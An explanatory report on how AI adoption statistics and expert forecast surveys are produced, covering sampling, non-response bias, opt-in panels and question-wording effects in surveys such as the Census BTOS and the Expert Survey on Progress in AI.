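# How AI trend reports and expert forecast surveys are made, and how far their percentages can be trusted

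## What a published percentage is made of

Reports on artificial intelligence (AI) publish many percentages and dates, such as the share of firms that use AI, the share of researchers who see a serious risk of human extinction, and the year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task. Statistical offices, universities, consultancies, research institutes and AI companies produce these figures, mostly from surveys. They ask thousands of people or firms a question, a fraction of them answer, and an analyst uses the answers to estimate figures for a much larger group.

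In early 2025, the main official survey of American businesses put the share of firms using AI at about 7%, while surveys of American workers found that 35% to 40% used it on the job. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), published by the St. Louis Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, attributes most of this gap to measurement. Both figures can be right, because a share of firms is a different quantity from a share of workers, and "using AI" meant different things in the two sets of questions.

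### From every firm in the country to one number

The 7% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau sends out every two weeks. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the steps in unusual detail, so it is a good example.

The percentage starts with a population, meaning everyone or everything that the figure describes. Here, the population is nearly all US businesses with employees. It excludes people who work alone, as well as farms, railroads, religious organisations, government bodies and a few others.

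Survey researchers can only contact firms that are on a list, called the sampling frame. The bureau builds a new frame each year from its register of businesses. The frame in use in mid-2026 was based on the 2023 register, and the bureau used later records only to remove firms that had closed or did not belong. A firm founded in 2024 therefore could not be selected. OPRE (2024), a research office in the US health department, calls such omissions coverage error. If young firms use AI more than old ones, the published figure will be a little low, however many firms reply.

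The bureau draws about 1.2 million businesses a year from the frame, taking the same share of businesses from nearly every combination of state and industry. It splits them into six groups of about 200,000 and sends the questionnaire to one group every two weeks. A different sample would have given a slightly different percentage, and this variation is called sampling error.

Firms then choose whether to answer, because the survey is voluntary. The response rate is the share of invited firms that answer. If the firms that answer differ from those that don't in what the survey measures, the result has non-response bias.

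The answers can also make a percentage misleading. In early 2025 the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks in producing goods or services. A firm that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements could truthfully answer no. The employee filling in the form may also not know whether colleagues use AI. Even well-informed people can answer in the wrong format. When Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers how many years away certain milestones were, some typed a calendar year, such as "2033" when they meant 10. The team corrected these answers by subtracting 2023, and nearly every survey involves small decisions like this.

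The next step is weighting, which counts some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. If 100 firms of one size class in one state received the BTOS questionnaire and 20 replied, each reply counts about five times. The bureau then repeats the adjustment by industry and size class. It does not use state, industry and size all at once, because many of the resulting groups would have fewer than ten replies and the weights would be unstable. Other surveys give large firms more weight so that their percentage is closer to the share of economic activity in firms that use AI than to the share of firms that use it.

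Finally, the bureau adds up the weights of the firms that said yes and divides by the total weight of all the firms that answered the question. The result may then appear in a headline as "the share of firms using AI", with no mention that the survey left out one-person businesses and counted only AI used in production during a two-week window.

Survey researchers call the sum of everything that can go wrong along this chain total survey error. *The total survey error framework*, a chapter in the textbook *Bit by Bit*, divides it into errors of representation (who answered) and errors of measurement (what you can infer from their answers). It also separates variance from bias. If you ran the same survey 1,000 times, variance would be the scatter of the results, and bias would be the distance between their average and the truth. A bigger sample reduces variance but not bias. Researchers can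 in principle estimate many of these errors separately, but Groves and Lyberg note in *Total survey error* (2010) that this takes a lot of work and that most surveys don't do it.

### What the margin of error covers

The one error that publishers routinely put a number on is sampling error. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives the usual convention: in 95 samples out of 100, the survey's result should land within the margin of what a survey of the whole population would have found. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* say yes, the margin is

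1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The margin of error is widest when *p* is 50%, and pollsters normally quote this widest margin. For the 2,778 people who answered Grace and colleagues in 2023, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,778) = 0.0186, or about 1.9 percentage points. A result of 50% would then mean something between 48.1% and 51.9%.

Adding respondents narrows the margin of error less as the sample grows. Going from 1,000 respondents to 2,000 takes only about one point off the margin. Subgroups have wider margins than the full sample. For 200 people within a sample of 1,000, the margin is 6.9 points. The margin is also wider when only some respondents see a question. In the survey of AI researchers, 774 people answered a question about the automation of all occupations, and the margin for a random sample of that size is 3.5 points. Weighting usually widens the margin further.

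The margin of 1.9 points covers only random sampling error. The Census Bureau warns that its own standard errors likewise do not measure systematic bias, and AAPOR goes further, saying that a poll has no measurable overall margin of error. The survey of AI researchers did not even draw a random sample, because Grace and colleagues wrote to every author whose address they could find. So 1.9 points is the margin that a random sample of that size would have had, and how much it means for this survey depends on how the people who did not reply would have answered.

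### The people who do not answer

Suppose 15% of those invited reply, which is about what Grace and colleagues achieved, and half of those who reply say yes. These yes-sayers make up 7.5% of everyone invited. The true share then depends entirely on the silent 85%:

| Share of the silent who would say yes | True share among all invited |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 67% |
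| 100% | 92.5% |

Cornesse and Bosnjak (2018), in *Is there an association between survey characteristics and representativeness?*, give the standard formula behind the table, in which bias equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the difference between the percentages for respondents and non-respondents. In the second row, the bias is 0.85 × (50 − 30), or 17 points, so the published figure is 50% when the true figure is 33%.

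The range from 7.5% to 92.5% is 85 points wide, which equals the percentage of people who did not reply. The margin of error for 2,778 people gives a range less than four points wide. The extremes of the wider range are implausible, but any reason for ruling them out has to come from outside the answers, for instance from what else is known about the people who did not reply. Even with a good response rate of 60%, if half of respondents said yes, the answers alone would leave a possible range of 30% to 70%.

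So a low response rate permits a large bias, but the evidence suggests that it often doesn't produce one. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013), a chapter of a review of the problem in American social science, describes a test in which the polling organisation Pew Research Center ran the same survey in two ways. Its usual method got a 25% response rate, and a slower, more persistent one got 50%. On 77 of 84 comparisons the results were statistically indistinguishable, and on the other seven they differed by 4 to 8 points. In *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, Groves and Peytcheva (2008) collected 59 studies designed to measure the bias directly and found very little correlation between its size and the rate of non-response.

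Later studies agree less about whether response rates affect how well a survey represents its population. Cornesse and Bosnjak pooled a wider set of studies and found that surveys with higher response rates represented their populations better. *Against All Odds* (Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska, 2025) examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020 and found that response rates fell by about seven or eight percentage points a decade but bias did not rise.

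That last result is reassuring for big, careful social surveys, but it carries over only weakly to a survey of AI researchers with a 15% response rate. Average response rates in the European projects ran from the low forties to the mid-sixties, and the paper questions whether the finding holds when rates are very low. The measure of bias was also narrow. Among respondents in two-person households made up of a heterosexual couple, half should be women, and the measure was how far the sample strayed from half. A survey can pass that test and still attract people with unusual opinions.

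For example, people who do volunteer work are also more willing to fill in questionnaires, so surveys with low response rates contain too many of them. According to the National Research Council, weighting cannot remove this excess because it appears within each demographic group as well as overall. Counting young men more heavily does not help if the young men who answered are disproportionately volunteers. Weighting did work in another case from the same chapter, where women answered a survey on adult education more often than men and weighting by sex solved the problem. Weighting corrects differences that the analyst can observe and has a population figure for. If people who are excited or worried about AI are more willing to answer questions about it, weighting by standard demographic variables will not correct for that.

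### Random samples and opt-in panels

The discussion so far assumes that the surveyor chose whom to ask. In a probability sample, as AAPOR (2022) defines it, the surveyor picks people at random from a frame that covers all or nearly all of the population. In an opt-in panel, people volunteer through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed questionnaires, and the surveyor picks from the volunteers. Because there is no frame, nobody can tell who is missing from the panel.

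Many figures about AI use come from panels of this second kind, including those in one of the best-known series on workers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. They paid a commercial panel that recruits online roughly two to four dollars per response, set quotas for demographic groups, and weighted the responses to correct the remaining imbalances.

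Cornesse, Blom and colleagues write in *A Review of Conceptual Approaches and Empirical Evidence on Probability and Nonprobability* that statistical theory gives grounds for trusting a random sample, whereas conclusions from an opt-in sample depend wholly on a model of who joined. A margin of error therefore means something different for an opt-in sample than for a random one. It rests on assumptions about what other samples gathered in the same way would have looked like, as Pew Research Center explains in *Variability of survey estimates*.

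Random panels are more accurate than opt-in samples on average, but not on every question. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* tested three panels of each kind against 28 benchmarks from official sources, using the same questions and almost 30,000 American adults surveyed in 2021. The random panels differed from the benchmarks by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Much of the opt-in error seems to have come from people who answered "yes" regardless of the question. Among opt-in respondents, 8% said yes to at least ten of sixteen yes/no questions, compared with 1% to 2% on the random panels. This habit could inflate the share of people who say they use AI. But the random panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points because they contained too many civic-minded people, while the opt-in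 samples came within 3 points.

A large sample does not by itself make a survey accurate. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccination in India in 2021 with the official count. The larger survey typically had 25,000 respondents and overestimated vaccination by 37 percentage points on average, while the smaller had 2,700 and overestimated it by 14.

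Bick and colleagues can reasonably defend their survey, because earlier American rounds matched government figures on hours, earnings and industry, which the quotas had not targeted. Their estimate of ChatGPT use, which is more relevant here, also agreed with one from a survey that sampled home addresses at random. A newer worry is that some respondents may be bots. In the talk *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026), a pollster who is openly scornful of these panels, cites a 2026 study that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases on most of the panels it tested and 41% on one.

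### Facts, opinions and forecasts

The benchmark tests depend on a more accurate count, which can exist only for a figure that reports a present fact, such as whether a firm used AI in a given fortnight. Even then, the result of one check does not necessarily hold for later surveys. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares German surveys of Covid vaccination with administrative records. Most of the early surveys were too low, and most of the later ones were too high. AI use has no official register, and the nearest substitutes, usage logs and payment records, also have gaps.

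A percentage that reports opinions can't be checked against an outside record. When 70% of the researchers who answered Grace and colleagues' survey said that society should give AI safety research more priority, the figure measured only what researchers think. Readers can still ask whether the people who answered resemble other researchers, and whether different wording would change the result. The team tested the wording by giving two definitions of safety research to different respondents, and found no significant difference.

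Forecasts are even harder to check. The same survey reported a 50% chance that by 2047 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Even if every AI researcher alive had answered and had understood the question perfectly, the result would be an exact record of what researchers expected in 2023, and it could still be wrong by decades. Until the event happens, the forecast can only be judged indirectly, by looking at how earlier forecasts by similar people turned out and whether the answers hold steady when the question is asked in another way.

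Some of the most quoted figures on AI combine two kinds of percentage. For example, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 38% to 51% is a share of people, which is subject to sampling and non-response errors. The 10% refers to the probability that each of those people gave to a future event, and a better sample would not improve that judgement.

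## Surveys of AI researchers: who is asked and who answers

Most headlines about what AI researchers expect are based on one survey series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2,778 people who answered Grace and colleagues took part in the 2023 round, still the latest with published results. Katja Grace, who leads the series, listed the 2024 results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods.

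### From 21,800 names to 2,778 answers

The survey population consists of people who published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a narrower group than "AI researchers". A doctoral student who was fifth author on a single paper counts as much as a professor with forty papers. People who build models at a company but publish nothing are excluded.

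Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses did not work. That left 18,459 people who could have received the invitation. Of these, 3,270 opened the questionnaire and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

Respondents could claim $50, or have it donated to charity, for about 16 minutes' work. The team chose this after a trial in which it offered $50 to one 5% of the list and nothing to another, and the group offered money responded substantially more often. Everyone also got an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on risk would not affect whether they took part. However, it included some of the organisers' names and links to earlier rounds, so recipients could have found out more.

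A 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was closer to 10%.

### Why so few people saw each question

One of the questions about human extinction got only 655 answers, and only about 250 people gave dates for any one of the 39 tasks on the list, such as folding laundry. A reader who sees these numbers may think that most respondents gave up halfway.

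The numbers are small because the survey software sent most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. The team had far more questions than anyone would answer in a quarter of an hour. The extinction question had three versions, which 1,321, 661 and 655 people answered, for a total of 2,637, or 95% of all respondents. Because the software chose these subsets at random, they aren't biased towards any opinion.

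On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most-skipped question, about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher, was answered by 90%, and 95% of respondents reached the end of the survey. AI Impacts considers the worst case, in which the 5% who left early and another 5% who skipped the extinction question were the least worried people in the sample. The true median answer to that question would then be the one now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

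This defence works less well for the 2022 round, where only 73% of the 738 respondents finished.

### The charge that worried researchers answer more often

The more serious doubt concerns the 85% who did not respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected complaints from several researchers after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the email because she generally doesn't reply to strangers who ask her to do more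 work.

Dietterich's refusal is the kind that biases a survey, because his reason for declining is related to how he would probably have answered. Mitchell's refusal does so only if busy people hold different views from people with time to spare. She suspects that the survey attracts junior researchers and those keen to be heard. She also objects that the sampling frame leaves out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics.

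Other critics point to AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that counts AI among the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of it went on payments meant to reduce bias. The funders' views could affect who replies only if recipients recognised the connection, and AI Impacts reports similar response rates whichever logos and affiliations it put on the invitation.

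A commenter called "lilly" made the statistical version of the charge on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Grace (2024) had presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Lilly argued that researchers who see little risk may not have bothered to open the survey, and that leading medical journals generally reject surveys with response rates below about 60% for this kind of reason. The 60% rule is crude, since response rates and bias were only weakly correlated in the studies that Groves and Peytcheva collected. Lilly also proposed drawing a random sample of perhaps 4,000 authors and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that her team had tried $100 the year before and "if anything it lowered the response rate". A smaller sample would still be worth having if the team followed up with people personally, since a high response rate among even a few hundred researchers would show how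 the majority who don't usually respond differ from those who do.

### What the checks found

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations replied 69% as often as the average invitee, which fits Mitchell's guess about junior researchers. People who had studied in Asia replied 84% as often.

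These gaps distort the results only where the groups answer differently. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either group. Citation counts made no significant difference to when people expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest and also gave higher median probabilities of extinction or something comparable. Counting them more heavily would make the results more alarming, the opposite of what the critics suspect.

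The team also asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the questionnaire explained as having a particular interest in the subject. AI safety researchers would presumably have chosen it, so they can't have been much more than a tenth of the sample. That limits how far they could have raised the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, which was 38%. Even if everyone who chose "a great deal" was in that group, the figure among the remaining respondents would be 31%.

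AI Impacts puts most weight on the related finding that respondents who had thought about the matter "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as the whole sample, 5%, for human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. So committed activists did not produce the 5% median. The finding supports the other headline figures less well. People who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities, so if the sample has too many of them, the mean and the share of respondents who answered above 10% are too high even though the median is unchanged.

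Checks of this kind also can't show what nonrespondents think, because all of these opinions come from people who answered. A researcher who has barely thought about AI risk but will spend 16 minutes on a questionnaire about the future may hold different views from an equally uninterested colleague who thinks such questionnaires are silly. Public records of gender, employer and citations don't distinguish the two.

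Only 492 people, under 3% of those who could have received the invitation, opened the questionnaire and left without answering. More than 80% never opened it, so to stay away because of their opinions, they would have had to infer its content from the organisers' names, the links or press coverage of earlier rounds. This somewhat reduces the concern that people's opinions affected whether they answered.

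### How large the difference would have to be

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to lilly on the forum, asked how big the bias would need to be to matter. Let *p* be the share of respondents who gave at least some stated probability to an extremely bad outcome, and suppose that people with this view were *r* times as likely to reply as everyone else. The true share among all invited authors is then

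*p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

In 2023, 38% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance and 58% gave it at least a 5% chance. The formula turns these into the following true shares:

| Worried researchers' likelihood of replying, relative to others (*r*) | True share giving at least 10% | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| two-thirds | 48% | 67% |
| equal | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 times | 29% | 48% |
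| 2 times | 23% | 41% |
| 3 times | 17% | 32% |

Christiano thought it implausible that response rates would differ by a factor of two or three between researchers with different opinions, since the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. The largest differences in response rate between demographic groups were a factor of around 1.5, and he took that as a reasonable guess for the effect of opinion too, in either direction.

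If he is right, the finding that a large minority of researchers see a serious risk is fairly safe, because 29% is still a large minority. The median is more sensitive. It drops below 5% once *r* passes about 1.4, which takes only a modest gap in response rates, such as 17.4% among the worried and 12.6% among the rest. Far more respondents answered above 10% on two of the three extinction questions than on the general question, so the medians for those two would not drop below 5% until the gap was somewhat larger.

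Researchers who refuse to take part because of their opinions are a smaller threat. Grace mentions a "tiny informal poll" suggesting that they might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. At 10%, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%. About one non-respondent in six would have to be this kind of refuser for the median to fall below 5%.

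### Other lists, other experts

The effect of the choice of list is easiest to see in an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which put the same short questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. Two of the groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, one on the philosophy of AI and one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-like ability. The other two were the members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

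| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The groups' median years for an even chance of machines that could do most human professions ranged only from 2040 to 2050. But the AGI enthusiasts put the chance of an extremely bad outcome three times as high as the most-cited authors did. They were also the most likely to reply, making up 20% of those invited but 42% of respondents. Weighting each group by the number invited would lower Müller and Bostrom's overall figure for an extremely bad outcome from 18% to about 12%.

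Müller and Bostrom worried about who had not responded. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first conference, had told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and emailed them again personally, and three answered. The two from the most-cited list expected human-level machines earlier than their group had, while the one philosopher's estimate fell between the other group's median and mean. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that sceptics had been less likely to respond, but they admitted that three answers are little evidence, and the views of the other 25 remain unknown.

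ESPAI avoids the worst of this by writing to every author it can reach at large general venues. When it expanded from two venues to six in 2023, researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the original two, and their HLMI dates differed by only about three months. But a similar survey found a lower figure for risk. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences, and 524 took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome in that survey was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The gap could have several causes, including chance and the way people round small probabilities. A mild excess of worried respondents in ESPAI would also produce a gap of about this size.

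The largest survey of AI researchers so far has a much lower response rate. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) received about 4,250 answers for their 2025 study, about 50% more than ESPAI. Only 4% of those invited replied, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. AI Impacts, a rival, says the UCL team chose its survey population by a method outsiders can't inspect, reported no attempt to measure non-response bias and excluded about 20% of the completed questionnaires.

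The UCL survey and ESPAI are closer than their very different headlines suggest. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team says its results suggest that researchers are not concerned. But the team had asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and a person can put a 5% chance on extinction and still name something else as the biggest worry. ESPAI's respondents did much the same when they rated a list of scenarios. The spread of false information came top, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern.

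The UCL results also show why ESPAI's shortage of industry researchers could matter on some questions. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of people in the AI industry would let companies train models on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics sided with the public and were even more likely than the public to insist on the creator's permission.

For a report published in 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts living in the United States, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. This list includes people who talk about AI policy or business without publishing research, and it leaves out everyone in China and Europe. An AAAI panel surveyed 475 people from the association's community for its 2025 report on the future of AI research, and 76% of them thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to lead to AGI. Many people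 who publish at machine-learning conferences never join a scientific society such as AAAI.

The most recent figure comes from *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The summary published with the article gives neither the list of people invited nor the share who replied, so the figure describes only the people who answered. In ESPAI 2023, 35% chose slower progress, but it would be premature to conclude that opinion has swung. ESPAI asked which rate of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future, which is a milder question than whether to stop, and the new survey may have reached quite different people.

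### Expert in what?

All these surveys draw authority from calling their respondents experts. Publishing at NeurIPS is good evidence that someone understands how AI systems work, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what will exist in 2047 or how governments and companies will behave in the meantime. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were "AI experts, not forecasting experts", and that specialists in other fields have often forecast poorly.

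Recent comparisons suggest that knowing the field helps somewhat, but not decisively. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey about when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. Superforecasters, whom researchers select for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests rather than for knowledge of AI, said 2028. In an earlier round, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026, but new models soon scored far higher.

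The best evidence in ESPAI's defence that activists didn't swamp the survey is that few respondents had thought hard about its subject. Only 7.6% had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI might arrive. But this also weakens the case for trusting their forecasts, because training neural networks doesn't add much to the value of a forecast from someone who has only read about the question occasionally. Christiano considered this a bigger complication than non-response, and Dietterich doubts that most respondents are doing any careful risk analysis.

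Grace replies that the survey is still useful even if the researchers turn out to be poor forecasters. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI takes the risk of extinction seriously, and thousands of answers from working researchers are enough to refute that.

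## How question wording changes expert forecasts

A forecast of 2047, or a 5% risk of extinction, is more informative if researchers would give roughly the same answer to a differently worded question. Comparing separate surveys rarely shows whether they would, because the respondents differ as well as the wording. In 2023, for example, 75% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs. In ESPAI, 47% of researchers thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. Grace and colleagues suggest that the ESPAI figure was lower because its scenario was harsher, but AI researchers may also worry less about jobs than the public does.

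ESPAI avoids this problem by randomly assigning its respondents to different wordings. With hundreds of people in each group, the groups have nearly the same mix of optimists and pessimists, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. If the two wordings are different ways of asking for the same information, the difference is called a framing effect.

### Naming a year or naming a chance

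In 2023, half of the respondents got every question about dates in a "fixed-probabilities" format, which asked how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got a "fixed-years" format, which asked for the chance that the milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The HLMI question said 40 years instead of 50. This was a mistake in an earlier round, and the team kept it so that the rounds stayed comparable.)

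Half the sample said how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach a given chance of arriving, and their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half gave the chance that HLMI would arrive within a given number of years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Someone with a settled view should give matching answers in either format. For example, a person who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years would answer "20 years" to one question and "50%" to the other.

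Grace and colleagues got both numbers by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. People in the fixed-years group never named a 50% year, so their figure depends more on the fitted curve. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. If the team had used only one question format, the published date would have been about 2040 or 2057.

One possible explanation is that people unsure of their answer tend to pick small numbers. This would suggest that HLMI is coming soon when they are asked for a number of years, and that it is far off when they are asked for a percentage. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but the effect is consistent in direction, as the fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

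The 17-year gap between formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined HLMI forecast between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The shift still seems real, because both rounds used both formats and most of the wording effect cancels out when you compare them. The team also separately checked the people who had named years, and their forecasts had moved significantly too. So ESPAI is better evidence that researchers' expectations changed in 2023 than for any particular date.

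A later survey used the same two formats for a different question. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked when an AI system would first have subjective experience, which they defined as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view". In May 2024 they surveyed 582 AI researchers, drawn from the same publication venues as ESPAI's, and 825 American adults. The raw medians were:

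| Question | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system exists in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Year with a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Year with a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted curves to these answers and found no significant difference between the formats in the year with a 50% chance. The raw answers about later dates did differ, however. Researchers who named years gave a 90% chance by 2100, but those who were given the year 2100 put the chance at only 70%. The public's answers were further apart, with a 90% chance by 2075 when people named years and a 60% chance by 2100 when they were given the year.

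Part of the reason is that people asked for a year could not answer "never". In a separate question, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI systems will never have subjective experience, and the median member of the public gave 25%. Anyone who puts more than 10% on "never" has no year by which the chance of subjective experience reaches 90%. At least half of the public gave such an answer but still had to name a year. ESPAI let people type "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years.

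The question format roughly doubled the forecast wait for HLMI but made no detectable difference to the 50% date for subjective experience, so analysts can't measure its effect on one question and use that to correct the answers to another.

### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI also asks about human-level machines in two ways. HLMI requires machines to be able to do "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) requires that "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could do the work of each occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, ESPAI tells respondents to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

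If machines can do every task, they should also be able to do every occupation, because occupations are made up of tasks. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI. The forecasts have put it much later in every published round:

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

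The choice of question affects the trend as well as the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "consistent shift toward earlier estimates" and cites the HLMI dates of 2061 and 2047. The FAOL date, however, first moved 26 years later, then 48 years earlier.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One possible cause is the preamble to the HLMI question, which included an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who got the FAOL question had no such instruction, so they could allow for wars and economic collapse.

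A rough calculation suggests that disruption to science can't explain much of the gap. The HLMI forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a straight line between them gives about 30% by 2037. The FAOL forecast for 2037 is 10%. To account for the difference alone, disruption would have to prevent two-thirds of the cases in which machines would otherwise have reached that level by 2037. Very few researchers can have thought that science was in that much danger over the next 14 years.

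The earlier questions are a more plausible cause. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and say when that would happen, so they had a hard case in mind when they reached FAOL. People who were asked about "every task" had no such prompt and may have pictured fairly ordinary tasks.

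The word "occupation" also seems to push dates back on its own, apart from any search for the hardest job. Respondents as a group gave later dates for surgeons and for AI researchers than for HLMI, so they expected machines to beat people at every task before machines could replace people in either occupation.

This could reflect a real difference in meaning. "Task" may suggest a short, well-specified piece of work, like folding laundry or writing simple Python code, which are both on ESPAI's list. "Occupation" suggests years of dealing with customers, emergencies and the undocumented parts of a job. If so, the researchers gave sensible answers to two different questions, and 2116 is their date for the harder achievement.

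The HLMI definition says "every task", and running a hospital ward for a year is a task, so respondents could only have meant something easier than FAOL by reading the definition loosely. The gap therefore looks mostly like a framing effect, with many people's answers depending more on what the question brought to mind than on what it literally said. A direct test would be to show the same people both definitions side by side, ask for both dates, and ask anyone who gave a later date for FAOL to explain why.

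Another of the survey's questions implies a date much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL one. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance to human level their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If someone who joined ten years ago thinks their area has covered a third of the distance, the area would need another 20 years at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This method covers one area at a time and assumes steady progress, although 60% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. Still, the result suggests that the FAOL date, 2116, is the outlier of the three.

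The Effective Altruism Forum post *is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites the gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts as a sign that "the experts aren't thinking carefully". That is probably fair for these two questions, which were part of a survey that typically took about 16 minutes.

### Four questions about catastrophe

Answers about extinction varied much less with the wording. Everyone in ESPAI was asked to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". At the end of the survey, each person also got one of the three extinction questions, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2023 results were:

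| Question | Answers | Gave at least 10% | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

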